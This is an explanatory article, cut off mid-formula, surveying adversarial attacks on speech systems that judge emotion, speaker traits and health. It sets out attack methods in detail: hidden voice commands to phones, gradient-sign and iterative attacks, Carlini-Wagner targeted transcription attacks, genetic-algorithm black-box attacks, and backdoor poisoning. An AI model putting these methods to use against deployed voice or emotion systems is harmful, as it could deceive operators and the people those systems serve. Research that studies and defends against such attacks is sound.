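# Adversarial attacks on systems that judge how people speak: emotion, speaker traits and health

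## What do paralinguistic systems do, and what does it mean to attack one?

Computational paralinguistics is the automatic inference of a speaker's states and traits from how they sound rather than from their words. A paralinguistic system takes a recording and outputs a label, such as "angry", "female" or "intoxicated", or a number, such as an age in years. Automatic speech recognition, which is better known, turns the same recording into text. *Paralinguistics in speech and language* (Schuller, Steidl and colleagues, 2013) lists uses including telephone portals that pass angry callers to specially trained agents, early detection of Parkinson's disease, and stress monitoring in surgery and piloting. Companies were already selling emotion, age and gender detection for call centres at the time.

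An adversarial attack on such a system slightly alters a recording, or tampers with the system's training data, so that the output is wrong but a listener hears nothing that would explain the error. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, Gong and Poellabauer (2018) say they are the first to study the problem in this field. They had voice-operated locks, lie detectors and medical diagnosis in mind.

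The contrast with transcription is clearest when the words stay the same. Livingstone and Russo (2018), in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, had 24 actors speak two bland sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", in eight tones, including angry and sad. The angry and sad versions of a sentence have the same transcript but different emotion labels. Major and Chatterjee (2026), in *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, found that, at normal intensity, pitch varied more within angry, disgusted and happy sentences than within calm, sad and fearful ones. Average loudness also changed with the emotion. Emotion and the other controlled factors explained 26 percent of the variance in how long the sentences lasted, and 52 percent once the statistical model allowed for differences between talkers.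 A speech emotion recognition (SER) system has to detect the emotional part of this variation and disregard the talker's habits, the words, the room and the microphone.

### States, traits and health

Researchers usually group the field's tasks by how long the characteristic being recognised lasts. Schuller and colleagues class emotion, stress and uncertainty as short-term states, and age, sex, height, personality and membership of a dialect or social group as long-term traits. They place sleepiness, intoxication, depression and other health conditions in between. *An Introduction to Silent Paralinguistics* (2025) uses the same three groups, as does *ParaLBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of thirteen tasks whose middle group includes influenza, stuttering and depression. The boundaries are rough, and Aalto University's textbook chapter *Paralinguistic speech processing*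 uses only two groups, counting fatigue and temporary health conditions as states.

Health conditions can pass in a week, like a cold, or advance over years, like a neurodegenerative disease. The time scale also determines how much speech a system needs. Aalto University notes that developers commonly infer emotion from a single utterance, but a health judgement based on one utterance is likely to be inaccurate and improves with repeated recordings of the same person. To falsify a health assessment based on repeated recordings, an attacker might have to alter many of them.

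Researchers disagree about whether recognising *who* is speaking belongs to the field. Schuller and colleagues treat identity as a set of long-term traits, Gong and Poellabauer count speaker verification among the applications, and Imperial College London's *Speech Analysis* lists identity with height and age. Aalto University says speaker recognition has traditionally been a separate problem but sees no need for a strict boundary. Zhang and colleagues name speaker identification as an application but include no such task in their benchmark. The dispute matters little for security, because a verification system also turns a recording into a decision about the speaker, and the same kinds of attack apply to it in principle.

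### From waveform to label

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the air pressure at one instant. At 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech, a four-second clip has 64,000 samples. The classical processing chain first shrinks this list by cutting the signal into overlapping frames, typically 10 to 30 milliseconds long and about 100 per second, and describing each frame by a few features.

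One such description is the spectrogram, which records how much energy each frame contains at each frequency. Many systems group the frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which, like the ear, has finer resolution at low pitches. To compress the result further into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), the software takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, applies a cosine transform, and keeps the first coefficients, which describe the broad shape of the spectrum. Gong and Poellabauer report that there are usually 13 to 39 of these numbers for a frame of 20 to 40 milliseconds. At 8,000 samples per second, such a frame contains 160 to 320 samples, so the MFCCs are too few to recover the original waveform exactly.

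But an emotion label applies to a whole utterance, and utterances differ in length. The classical solution is to summarise each feature over time with statistics such as its mean, spread and extremes. To build the feature set for a 2010 competition, Schuller and colleagues took 38 descriptors per frame, added the rate of change of each to make 76, and applied 21 statistics to get 1,596 values. They then dropped 16 that carried no information and added two more, for a total of 1,582. A conventional classifier, such as a support vector machine, then learned the boundaries between classes in this 1,582-dimensional space from labelled examples.

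Current systems mostly replace the hand-designed features with a self-supervised speech encoder, a neural network such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM that has learned general patterns of speech from large amounts of unlabelled audio. In the design of Zhang and colleagues, the encoder converts the recording into a sequence of vectors, a projection layer brings these to a standard size, and a Transformer network combines information across the sequence. Two final layers convert the first vector of the Transformer's output into a probability for each class. For tasks with a numerical answer, such as age, the last step is regression instead of classification. Encoders outperformed hand-designed features on most of the benchmark's tasks, although a feature set built for emotion did about as well as some of them on emotion and sentiment.

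### Where the labels come from

Training and testing need recordings with known answers. The speaker's own details usually provide the answer for age or sex. No instrument measures emotion, so most research has relied on actors and panels of listeners. Three corpora recur throughout the literature.

EmoDB, the Berlin Database of Emotional Speech, contains about 800 German recordings by ten actors, according to *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models* (Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2024). The actors spoke ten sentences in seven emotional tones, including boredom, in an anechoic chamber, and 20 listeners assessed the recordings. RAVDESS is larger and in English. Its 7,356 recordings include song and video, and the speech part comes from only 1,440 distinct spoken utterances. Its creators, Livingstone and Russo, chose 24 actors from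 58 who auditioned, partly for the accuracy and intensity of their expressions, and collected ten ratings per recording from a pool of 247 people.

*IEMOCAP* (Busso, Bulut and colleagues, 2008) comes closer to conversation. It contains about twelve hours of recordings of ten people in paired scenes, which were partly scripted and partly improvised, according to the University of Southern California, which distributes the corpus. At least three annotators judged each utterance, both by category and on scales for valence (unpleasant to pleasant), activation (calm to excited, also called arousal) and dominance. Experimenters seldom use all the categories. Zhang and colleagues follow a common practice by keeping four classes (angry, sad, neutral and happy) and merging "excited" into "happy". This leaves 5,531 of 10,039 utterances and excludes much of the corpus's less clear-cut speech from the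 test.

The "correct" emotion in these corpora is therefore what an actor intended or a panel agreed on, rather than a measurement of what anyone felt. Schuller and colleagues add that systems trained on acted speech do markedly worse on other kinds of speech. This limits how far results on these corpora, including the results of attacks, apply to real telephone calls.

Unequal class sizes create another problem, since in natural speech neutral utterances far outnumber fearful ones. If 90 of 100 clips are neutral, a system that answers "neutral" every time is 90 percent accurate and useless. The field's standard remedy is unweighted average recall, which *The ACM Multimedia 2023 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge* (2023) traces back to the first competition in the series in 2009. The recall $R_i$ of a class is the share of its clips that the system labels correctly, and the measure is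 the plain mean over all $C$ classes, as *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) sets out for IEMOCAP:

$$\text{UAR} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} R_i$$

The always-neutral system scores 100 percent on one class and zero on the other, so its average is 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues report a real example of this failure on a seven-emotion corpus of television dialogue. One version of wav2vec 2.0 had an accuracy of 48.1 percent but a mean per-class score of 14.3 percent, or one in seven, which is what a system gets by giving every clip the same label.

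Papers name accuracy measures inconsistently. *MERaLiON-SER* (2025) gives "balanced accuracy" as a synonym for unweighted average recall, and Zhang and colleagues call the same quantity "unweighted accuracy". But *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) uses "unweighted accuracy" for plain overall accuracy, which unweighted average recall was meant to replace.

Chance level is a useful reference point for assessing attacks. With four classes, random guessing yields an unweighted average recall of 25 percent, and an attack that changes every correct answer to a wrong one yields zero. A score well below chance therefore suggests that someone caused the errors deliberately, because ordinary noise would at most reduce the system to guessing.

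### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs although a human judges it as before. Gong and Poellabauer state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be the waveform, written as a list of samples, let $f$ be the classifier, and let $\eta$ be the perturbation, the signal that the attacker adds. The attacker wants to

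$$\text{minimise } \lVert \eta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\eta) \neq f(x).$$

This means finding the smallest added signal that changes the output. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the signal's size. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single sample, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. An exact solution is rarely possible for deep networks, so many attackers fix a limit in advance, the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, and look for the most damaging perturbation within it.

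No term in the formula represents a listener. Keeping $\lVert\eta\rVert$ small is an imperfect substitute for requiring that people's judgement stay the same. If the added signal made a voice sound sad to people, the label "sad" would be correct and there would be no adversarial example.

Audio researchers often express the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which compares the average power of the speech with that of the added signal:

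$$\text{SNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{perturbation}}}$$

Power here is the mean of the squared samples. Suppose samples run from −1 to 1, the speech has a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1, and the perturbation moves every sample up or down by 0.001. The amplitudes differ by a factor of 100 and the powers by a factor of 10,000, so the ratio is 40 decibels. A perturbation ten times as large lowers the ratio to 20 decibels. A higher ratio means a fainter perturbation relative to the speech, but the ratio can mislead because it is based on averages. A steady hiss that loud speech masks may be quite audible in a pause.

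### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen label $t$, so that $f(x+\eta)=t$. For example, an untargeted attack on an angry call can produce any label except "angry", but a targeted attack might have to produce "happy", which is usually harder. With only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the error the attacker intended, so targeted and untargeted rates are hard to compare.

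In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute exactly how changing each sample affects the output. A black-box attacker can at most submit recordings and see the model's outputs. Some black-box methods make many small trial changes and track how the scores change. The boundary attack, one of the two black-box methods in the study by Facchinetti and colleagues, needs only the final label. It starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original while the model still gets it wrong.

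A black-box attacker may also need no queries, because an adversarial example made against one model often fools another, a property called transferability. The attacker can train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and send the resulting recording to the real system. Gong and Poellabauer expected this to work better the more similar the two models are in structure.

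These are all evasion attacks, because they change the input to a trained model without changing the model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training data. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning in which the attacker pairs a chosen sound, the trigger, with a chosen label in some training clips. The trained model then gives the attacker's label to recordings that contain the trigger and works normally on others.

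### The fast gradient sign method

Most white-box attacks rest on the gradient. During training, a loss function $J$ measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label $y$, and the training algorithm calculates how $J$ would change with each of the model's parameters $\theta$, then adjusts the parameters to lower it. An attacker holds the parameters still and calculates how $J$ would change with each sample of the *recording*. That list of sensitivities is the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$. The fast gradient sign method uses only its signs:

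$$\eta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker adds $\epsilon$ to each sample whose increase would raise the loss and subtracts $\epsilon$ from each sample whose increase would lower it. This takes only one calculation, and no sample changes by more than the budget.

Gong and Poellabauer use a single artificial neuron that takes in the whole waveform to explain why such tiny steps can matter. If the waveform has $n$ samples and the neuron's weights have average magnitude $m$, the perturbation shifts the neuron's activation by $\epsilon m n$, because the changes to all the samples push the activation in the same direction. With random noise of the same size, the changes mostly cancel, so the typical effect grows only with the square root of $n$. For the four-second clip of 64,000 samples and weights of equal magnitude, the aligned perturbation has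 about 250 times the effect of the random noise at the same signal-to-noise ratio. Real networks are not single linear neurons, so this figure illustrates the mechanism but can't be used to predict the effect on a particular system.

The formula treats the loss as if it rose in a straight line from the original recording. The iterative form, the basic iterative method, takes shorter steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each:

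$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The clip operation keeps every sample within $\epsilon$ of its original value, so the total change stays within the budget however many steps the attacker takes. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label. Many later experiments use projected gradient descent, which commonly runs the same procedure from a random starting point inside the budget.

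## Why did research on audio attacks concentrate on transcription?

The early attacks on speech systems were designed to make a phone carry out a spoken command that its owner could not understand, and did not involve emotion or health.

### Hidden voice commands

Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Cocaine Noodles*, exploited the fact that a speech recogniser discards much of the signal when it computes MFCCs. They computed the MFCCs of a recorded command with deliberately coarse settings, then converted them back into sound. The result kept enough detail for the recogniser but lost much of what people need to understand speech. When the researchers played their selected commands from loudspeakers about 30 centimetres from a Samsung phone running Google's assistant, all of them worked, including ones that opened a website and sent a text message. More than 95 percent of paid listeners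 understood a normal "OK Google" perfectly, while most misheard the mangled version. The researchers had chosen their final commands partly because listeners found them difficult, so the test shows that such sounds exist but gives little evidence of how often the method produces them.

A year later, several of the same researchers tested normal and mangled versions of three commands on two phones with background noise in *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016). The phones correctly interpreted 60 percent of the mangled commands and 85 percent of the normal ones. Listeners understood about 41 percent of the mangled commands and 81 percent of the normal ones. The results varied widely by command. The mangled "OK Google" worked 95 percent of the time, and only 22 percent of listeners' transcriptions captured it. But 94 percent of transcriptions captured the mangled "call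 911", more than for the clean recording.

In the second half of the study, the researchers assumed full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. They used gradient descent to build the sound from scratch and gave each speech sound about four frames instead of the usual dozen or so, which is long enough for Sphinx but too short for people. One command took 32 hours to compute. Sphinx recognised it 82 times out of 100 when it was played from a loudspeaker half a metre away. Listeners transcribed commands of this kind 377 times and got the meaning right once.

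Gong and Poellabauer point out that these sounds are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they don't resemble legitimate speech. A listener hears a strange noise and may become suspicious. The next attacks altered ordinary recordings and tried to keep them sounding ordinary.

### Attacks on neural transcription

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, began from a limitation of the existing methods, most of which worked only for classification. The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words relative to the length of the correct text. It changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Their substitute, also called Houdini, multiplies the score by a quantity that does vary smoothly:

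$$\ell_H = P_{\gamma\sim N(0,1)}\big[g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)<\gamma\big]\cdot \ell(\hat y,y)$$

Here $g$ is the score the network gives a transcript, $y$ is the correct transcript, $\hat y$ is the network's output, and $\ell$ is the word error rate. The first factor is the probability that the correct transcript's score minus the output's score is less than $\gamma$, a random number drawn from a standard normal distribution. An attacker can calculate how each sample of the recording affects this factor and use that to push the network towards transcripts with a high word error rate.

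Cisse and colleagues used this loss, Houdini, to attack a network based on DeepSpeech 2 and described the result as the first successful attack on a deep speech recogniser. In an ABX listening test, where people hear two clips and decide which one a third matches, participants could not tell the altered audio from the original. Google Voice also mistranscribed an example made on the researchers' own network. In targeted attacks, however, Houdini could only produce transcripts that sounded similar to the original phrase.

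Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, removed that restriction. They attacked Mozilla's open implementation of DeepSpeech with full knowledge of its parameters, solving

$$\text{minimise } \lVert\eta\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\eta,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\eta)\le\tau$$

where $t$ is the phrase that the attacker wants and $\ell$ is the loss that DeepSpeech's developers use in training. The constant $c$ sets the balance between a quiet perturbation and a successful one. The constraint limits the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the speech, and each time the procedure found a solution, the researchers lowered the limit $\tau$ and continued until they could find no more.

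They took 100 clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection, and picked ten wrong target phrases at random for each. They counted only exact matches as successes, and the attack succeeded for every target. The mean distortion was −31 decibels, which means the perturbation's peak was roughly 3 percent of the speech's peak in amplitude and below 0.1 percent in power. The power figure may be the basis of their claim that the altered audio is "over 99.9% similar". The same method also caused classical music to be transcribed as speech and speech to produce no transcript.

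Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour on a single graphics card to compute each adversarial example. Playing an example through a loudspeaker and recording it again, or adding a little random noise, stopped it from working. They could make their examples withstand noise, but only by making the perturbation about 10 decibels louder.

A limit on peak loudness takes little account of how hearing works. A loud sound masks fainter ones close to it in frequency, so an attacker can add more energy at those frequencies than at others. Later in 2018, a psychoacoustic attack used a model of hearing to keep the perturbation below the threshold of hearing at each frequency. Against Kaldi, another open-source recogniser, it succeeded in up to 98 percent of cases and took less than two minutes for a ten-second file. Listeners noticed none of the hidden phrases and understood the original words as well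 as before.

### Why words came first

Researchers say they focused on transcription because voice assistants act on words. Vaidya and colleagues list what an attacker could make an assistant do: text a premium number that earns the attacker money, open a web page that installs malware, or put every phone in earshot into airplane mode. The assistants of the time did not check who was speaking. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) adds that they often execute commands from any nearby device that can play audio. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, an overview of the security of speech recognition, worry that people use their voices to unlock houses and cars and to buy things. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, imagine a patient whose request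 for medical help is transcribed as a statement that all is well.

The danger of attackers commanding people's phones explains the work on hidden commands in 2015 and 2016 well, but it explains later work less well. Carlini and Wagner's examples failed when played through a loudspeaker, so they could not have commanded a phone from across a room. By then the technical challenge probably motivated researchers as much as the danger did. Carlini and Wagner say that targeted attacks on transcription had "proven difficult", and Cisse and colleagues present classification as the case that existing methods already handled. A researcher looking for a hard problem therefore had little reason to choose an emotion classifier. Neither paper draws that conclusion about paralinguistics, but it follows from how they describe the field.

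Making a system transcribe a phrase the attacker chose is also unusually convincing evidence. Anyone who hears one sentence and reads a different one on the screen can see that the attack worked. If a system labels a neutral clip "sad", the label may be an ordinary mistake, and showing otherwise takes many clips and a comparison with the normal error rate. Carlini and Wagner make part of this argument when they call untargeted errors in audio "usually not interesting", because turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an attacker. This is reasonable for transcription but not for a system with four possible answers, where an untargeted attack on an angry caller removes the one label that matters. The idea that researchers were drawn to chosen phrases because they make striking demonstrations is an inference.

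The availability of open models and data may also have drawn research toward transcription, and the evidence for this is good but circumstantial. The transcription systems Sphinx, DeepSpeech and Kaldi were free to download, and Carlini and Wagner released their code and examples. Huynh and colleagues describe eight speech datasets for transcription, including LibriSpeech with about 1,000 hours and Common Voice with 13,905. IEMOCAP, an emotion dataset, has about twelve hours. That is still plenty for testing an attack, since Carlini and Wagner needed only 100 clips. Scarce data would therefore have made it harder to build strong emotion classifiers more than it made it harder to attack them.

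The remaining explanation, which is plausible but which none of these authors offers, is that paralinguistic products were rarer and their failures harder to notice. The call-centre products already on sale by 2013 were possible targets, but a call centre would have had trouble spotting an attack because it has no correct emotion label to compare with the system's output. A garbled transcript, by contrast, is obvious to anyone who reads it. Gong and Poellabauer say only that the threat had "not yet found widespread attention" among paralinguistics researchers, and do not explain why.

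### Was transcription really the only target?

Gong and Poellabauer also write that, to the best of their knowledge, all earlier speech-related attacks targeted speech-to-text systems. They mention work on music separately from the speech attacks, although it came first. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen published an attack on music classifiers in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* in July 2015, a month before Vaidya and colleagues presented their mangled commands.

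*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018), first presented at a workshop in December 2017, is a less clear-cut case. Its subtitle refers to adversarial examples "Against Automatic Speech Recognition", but the system it attacks produces no text. The system takes a one-second clip and chooses one label from a short list of commands such as "yes", "no", "left" and "stop". The abstract calls it a "speech classification model", and *Adversarial Example Devastation and Detection on Speech Recognition System* (2021) also describes it as essentially a multi-class classifier.

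The attack needs only the probability that the model gives to each label. It uses a genetic algorithm, which works in rounds:

1. The program makes a set of copies of the clip and adds random noise to some of the samples in each.
2. It submits every copy to the model and scores it by the probability of the target label.
3. It picks pairs of copies, favouring high scores, and mixes each pair into a new copy.
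4. It occasionally adds a little more noise, then returns to the second step, for at most 500 rounds.

The noise changes only the lower 8 of the 16 bits in each sample, so no sample moves by as much as 1 percent of the full range. Alzantot and colleagues took 500 clips and tried to get each one labelled as each of the nine other commands, 4,500 attempts in all. They succeeded in 87 percent of these attempts, with a median time of 37 seconds. When any wrong label counted as success, they succeeded every time. Twenty-three listeners labelled 1,500 of the successful clips, and heard the original word 89 percent of the time and the attacker's word 0.6 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent or so, the noise had damaged the word for people too.

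Alzantot and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm because they believed an attacker could not efficiently compute gradients through the MFCC stage. Carlini and Wagner did so a month later, but the genetic algorithm remained useful for black-box attacks.

Their classifier still judges which word someone said, so it lies outside paralinguistics, but in form it is much closer to an emotion classifier than to DeepSpeech. Speaker verification is a more direct exception. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) cites a January 2018 preprint that describes an attack on it, co-written by Joseph Keshet, who also co-wrote *Houdini*. Gong and Poellabauer's claim therefore looks sound for November 2017, when they first posted their paper, but it was out of date by December 2018, when the workshop version appeared with the sentence still in it. This does not affect their priority on emotion and other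 speaker states.

### The balance since then

Researchers soon stopped neglecting speaker recognition. The two 2019 papers named above, on hidden voice attacks and on "Kenansville", present attacks on both speech recognition and speaker recognition, and a large literature on fooling speaker recognition has followed. The practical motive is much the same as for voice commands, since a wrong decision about identity can unlock an account or a door.

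Emotion, other traits and health have had far less attention than transcription, but it is difficult to say by what factor because the surveys that might supply a count tend to cover a single task. Chen and colleagues and Huynh and colleagues both limit their surveys to attacks on speech recognition, and Chen and colleagues mention another team that had independently written an overview of the same subject. Transcription thus had at least three overviews of its own by 2022, even though Chen and colleagues considered audio much less studied than images. This count only roughly indicates the imbalance, and it predates the most recent work on emotion.

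Research on transcription has continued into 2026. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attack live speech, where an attacker can't adapt the perturbation to words not yet spoken. Their program transcribes the first few seconds and uses the language model Llama 3 to predict how the sentence will continue. A second network uses the sound so far and the predicted text to generate three seconds of perturbation for the words to come. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the attack raised the word error rate of a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser from about 2 percent to 35.6 percent, roughly three times the effect of the best earlier attack on live transcription.

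When the researchers assumed no delay between listening and attacking, the method outperformed projected gradient descent with access to the whole recording. This assumption favors the method, because the program needs about 0.6 seconds to produce its perturbation. The attack is untargeted, a kind that Carlini and Wagner had considered uninteresting, but it causes about one error for every three words, which is much more damaging than a misspelling. Xie and colleagues mention a real-time attack from 2019 that worked on a keyword classifier, but they distinguish it from attacks on speech recognition. They use that term more strictly than Alzantot and colleagues did in their subtitle.

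## How does attacking a label or a score differ from attacking a transcript?

A transcript is a sequence of outputs, and an attacker who wants a particular sentence has to control all of them in the right order. DeepSpeech, the transcription network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it outputs a probability for every letter, for the space, and for a blank symbol that stands for no character. A four-second clip therefore yields 200 sets of probabilities, while an emotion classifier usually yields one set for the same clip.

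### Aligning a phrase with the sound

Nobody labels training recordings frame by frame, so a developer knows which letters a person spoke but not when. DeepSpeech's training method, connectionist temporal classification, deals with this by adding up every possible timing. A sequence of frame symbols becomes text in two steps: merge neighbouring repeats, then delete the blanks. With three frames, and a dash for the blank, five sequences produce "ab": aab, abb, ab–, a–b and –ab. The probability of a phrase $p$ is the sum over all such sequences, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

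$$\Pr(p\mid x)=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi(p)}\ \prod_{i=1}^{N} q_i(\pi_i),\qquad \text{loss}=-\log\Pr(p\mid x)$$

Here $\Pi(p)$ is the set of sequences that reduce to $p$, $N$ is the number of frames, and $q_i(\pi_i)$ is the probability the network gives to $\pi_i$, the sequence's symbol in frame $i$. The developer trains the network by adjusting it to lower the loss for the correct phrase, whereas an attacker adjusts the recording to lower the loss for a different phrase.

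This loss is somewhat wasteful for an attacker. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the network already outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter has to change, but the loss also falls when the first three become more certain, so the optimiser spends some of the perturbation on them. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage. They took the alignment $\pi$ that their first attack had found, held it fixed, and gave each frame a loss that vanishes as soon as the desired symbol is ahead of all others:

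$$\ell_i=\max\Big(\max_{s\neq\pi_i} q_i(s)-q_i(\pi_i),\ 0\Big)$$

Their paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which contradicts its explanation. They also gave each frame its own weight, because some characters are harder to produce than others. The mean distortion fell from −31 to −38 decibels, but the examples worked reliably only against greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest symbol in each frame. Against a beam search, which compares many candidate phrases, the output was often close to the target but not an exact match.

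Each extra character in the target transcript required about 0.1 decibels more distortion, but a longer original sentence made the attack easier. The two effects seemed to cancel out, although Carlini and Wagner could not establish this statistically.

### One decision per recording

For a classifier with one output, the corresponding loss has a single term. If $z_k$ is the score that the network gives to class $k$ and the attacker wants class $t$, the loss is

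$$\ell(x+\eta)=\max\Big(\max_{k\neq t} z_k(x+\eta)-z_t(x+\eta),\ 0\Big).$$

An attacker targeting a label or score doesn't have to time the changes to match particular words and can use every sample of the recording to push the same decision, so small changes can add up over a long clip. A label also has far fewer possible values than a transcript. A four-emotion classifier has three wrong answers, while the 26 letters and the space make about $4\times10^{28}$ strings of 20 characters.

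Other things being equal, this makes a targeted attack easier on a label than on a transcript. An untargeted attack is easier on a transcript, since one wrong letter anywhere changes it. A single label may also be harder to change when the attacker can alter only part of a recording, because the unaltered frames still count towards it.

The form of the output doesn't settle how robust a given model is. That depends on how far the correct answer is ahead and on how strongly the scores respond to each sample. In the simplest case, a two-class linear model decides by the sign of $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$, and the smallest change per sample that can flip the decision is

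$$\epsilon_{\min}=\frac{|s(x)|}{\lVert w\rVert_1},$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Two models with one output each can differ in this ratio by any factor.

Gong and Poellabauer trained the same network designs on the same corpus for two tasks, gender and emotion, with two classes each. The models made errors at similar rates on clean speech, but as the perturbation budget grew, errors on emotion rose much faster than errors on gender. The number of outputs can't explain this difference, because it was the same for both tasks. Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech also succeeded every time, even though DeepSpeech produces a long sequence of outputs.

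### When the output is a score

Many paralinguistic systems output a numerical score. *iMiGUE-Speech* (2026), a dataset of athletes' post-match interviews, includes a test in which a wav2vec 2.0 model predicts scores for arousal, valence and dominance. The test uses scales because they often capture the small fluctuations of spontaneous speech better than categories do. A score has no class boundary, and almost any perturbation will move it slightly, so the condition $f(x+\eta)\neq f(x)$, which defines success against a classifier, is nearly useless for judging whether an attack on a score has succeeded.

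Researchers have used two replacements. With $g$ for the regression model and $y$ for the true value, an untargeted attacker makes the error as large as the budget allows:

$$\text{maximise } \big(g(x+\eta)-y\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\eta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

A targeted attacker chooses a direction and a margin $t$, and looks for the smallest perturbation that moves the output at least that far:

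$$\text{minimise } \lVert\eta\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x+\eta)\ge g(x)+t.$$

The most fully worked-out example of the targeted attack comes from brain signals. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, attacked models that estimate a driver's drowsiness or a person's reaction time from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Their loss measures how much of the margin is still missing, and it stays at zero once the output has moved far enough:

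$$\ell(x')=\max\{\,g(x)+t-g(x'),\ 0\,\}$$

They use this loss in two familiar attacks. One is the basic iterative method, with each step lowering the loss. The other follows an attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for image classifiers, and minimises $\lVert\eta\rVert_2+c\,\ell(x+\eta)$. A binary search lowers the constant $c$ after a success and raises it after a failure, and the program keeps the smallest perturbation that has worked. The inputs must stay between 0 and 1, so the program writes each one as $\tfrac12(\tanh\omega+1)$, which can't leave that range, and optimises $\omega$.

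With a margin of 0.2, both attacks succeeded on close to 100 percent of recordings. For a small neural network that estimated drowsiness in drivers it had been trained on, the Carlini-Wagner form raised the mean output from 0.37 to 0.57, almost exactly the required amount. The iterative form overshot to 0.62 and added about three times as much distortion, but needed much less computation. Random noise slightly stronger than either perturbation left the mean at 0.37 and never succeeded. Examples made against the neural network also shifted the output of a linear model, and examples made against the linear model shifted the output of the network, though by less than they shifted the original target.

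These success rates measure control over the model's output rather than error. Meng and colleagues state the goal relative to the true value $y$, but they calculate the loss and the success rate relative to the model's own output on the clean signal, $g(x)$. If a driver's true drowsiness is 0.5 and the model estimates 0.3, an attack that raises the estimate to 0.5 counts as a success even though it corrects the estimate. On average, the attacks did make the estimates worse. The same network's root-mean-square error rose from 0.14 to 0.24. That increase was modest, given that the typical error was already between 0.21 and 0.24 before any attack when the researchers tested models on people whose data they had left out of training.

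A more recent untargeted attack used music. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) attacked networks that predict eight ratings, including tension, energy and tenderness, for each of 360 film soundtrack excerpts. They used the basic iterative method to maximise the mean squared error, limiting the perturbation to 0.001 and running up to 1,000 steps. On clean music, the mean absolute error was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under attack, the outputs for some emotions went far outside that scale.

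The error grew more in two ordinary networks than in versions trained partly on attacked music or in a network that first estimates seven musical qualities, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and calculates the emotions from those. The researchers report that this last network's advantage over the ordinary ones was statistically significant. However, their test appears to count each of 36 excerpts ten times, once per training run, which would overstate the significance.

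An operator could limit the largest errors by clipping the output to between 0 and 1, so the size of an unbounded error is a poor measure of the harm an attacker could do. The perturbations were also probably audible. Their signal-to-noise ratios were roughly 32 to 37 decibels, and Hoedt and colleagues cite earlier work in which listeners could perceive fainter perturbations, at about 40 decibels, moderately well. They ran no listening test, because they wanted to compare the sensitivity of models.

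Published attacks on arousal or valence scores predicted from speech are very hard to find, and there may be none. Facchinetti and colleagues compared seven attacks on speech emotion models, but those models all choose a category. In *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation to Improve the Performance of Emotion Recognition*, Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2021) attacked models of activation (arousal) and valence, but they had divided each scale into low, medium and high, so the attack only had to push a prediction into a different category. The loss used on brain signals would work for any speech model whose gradient an attacker can compute, but it is unknown how far it would move an arousal score before listeners noticed.

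### Measuring agreement between scores

The usual measure for emotion scores is the concordance correlation coefficient. For predictions $\hat y$ and raters' values $y$ over a set of recordings,

$$\text{CCC}=\frac{2\rho\,\sigma_{\hat y}\,\sigma_y}{\sigma_{\hat y}^2+\sigma_y^2+(\mu_{\hat y}-\mu_y)^2},$$

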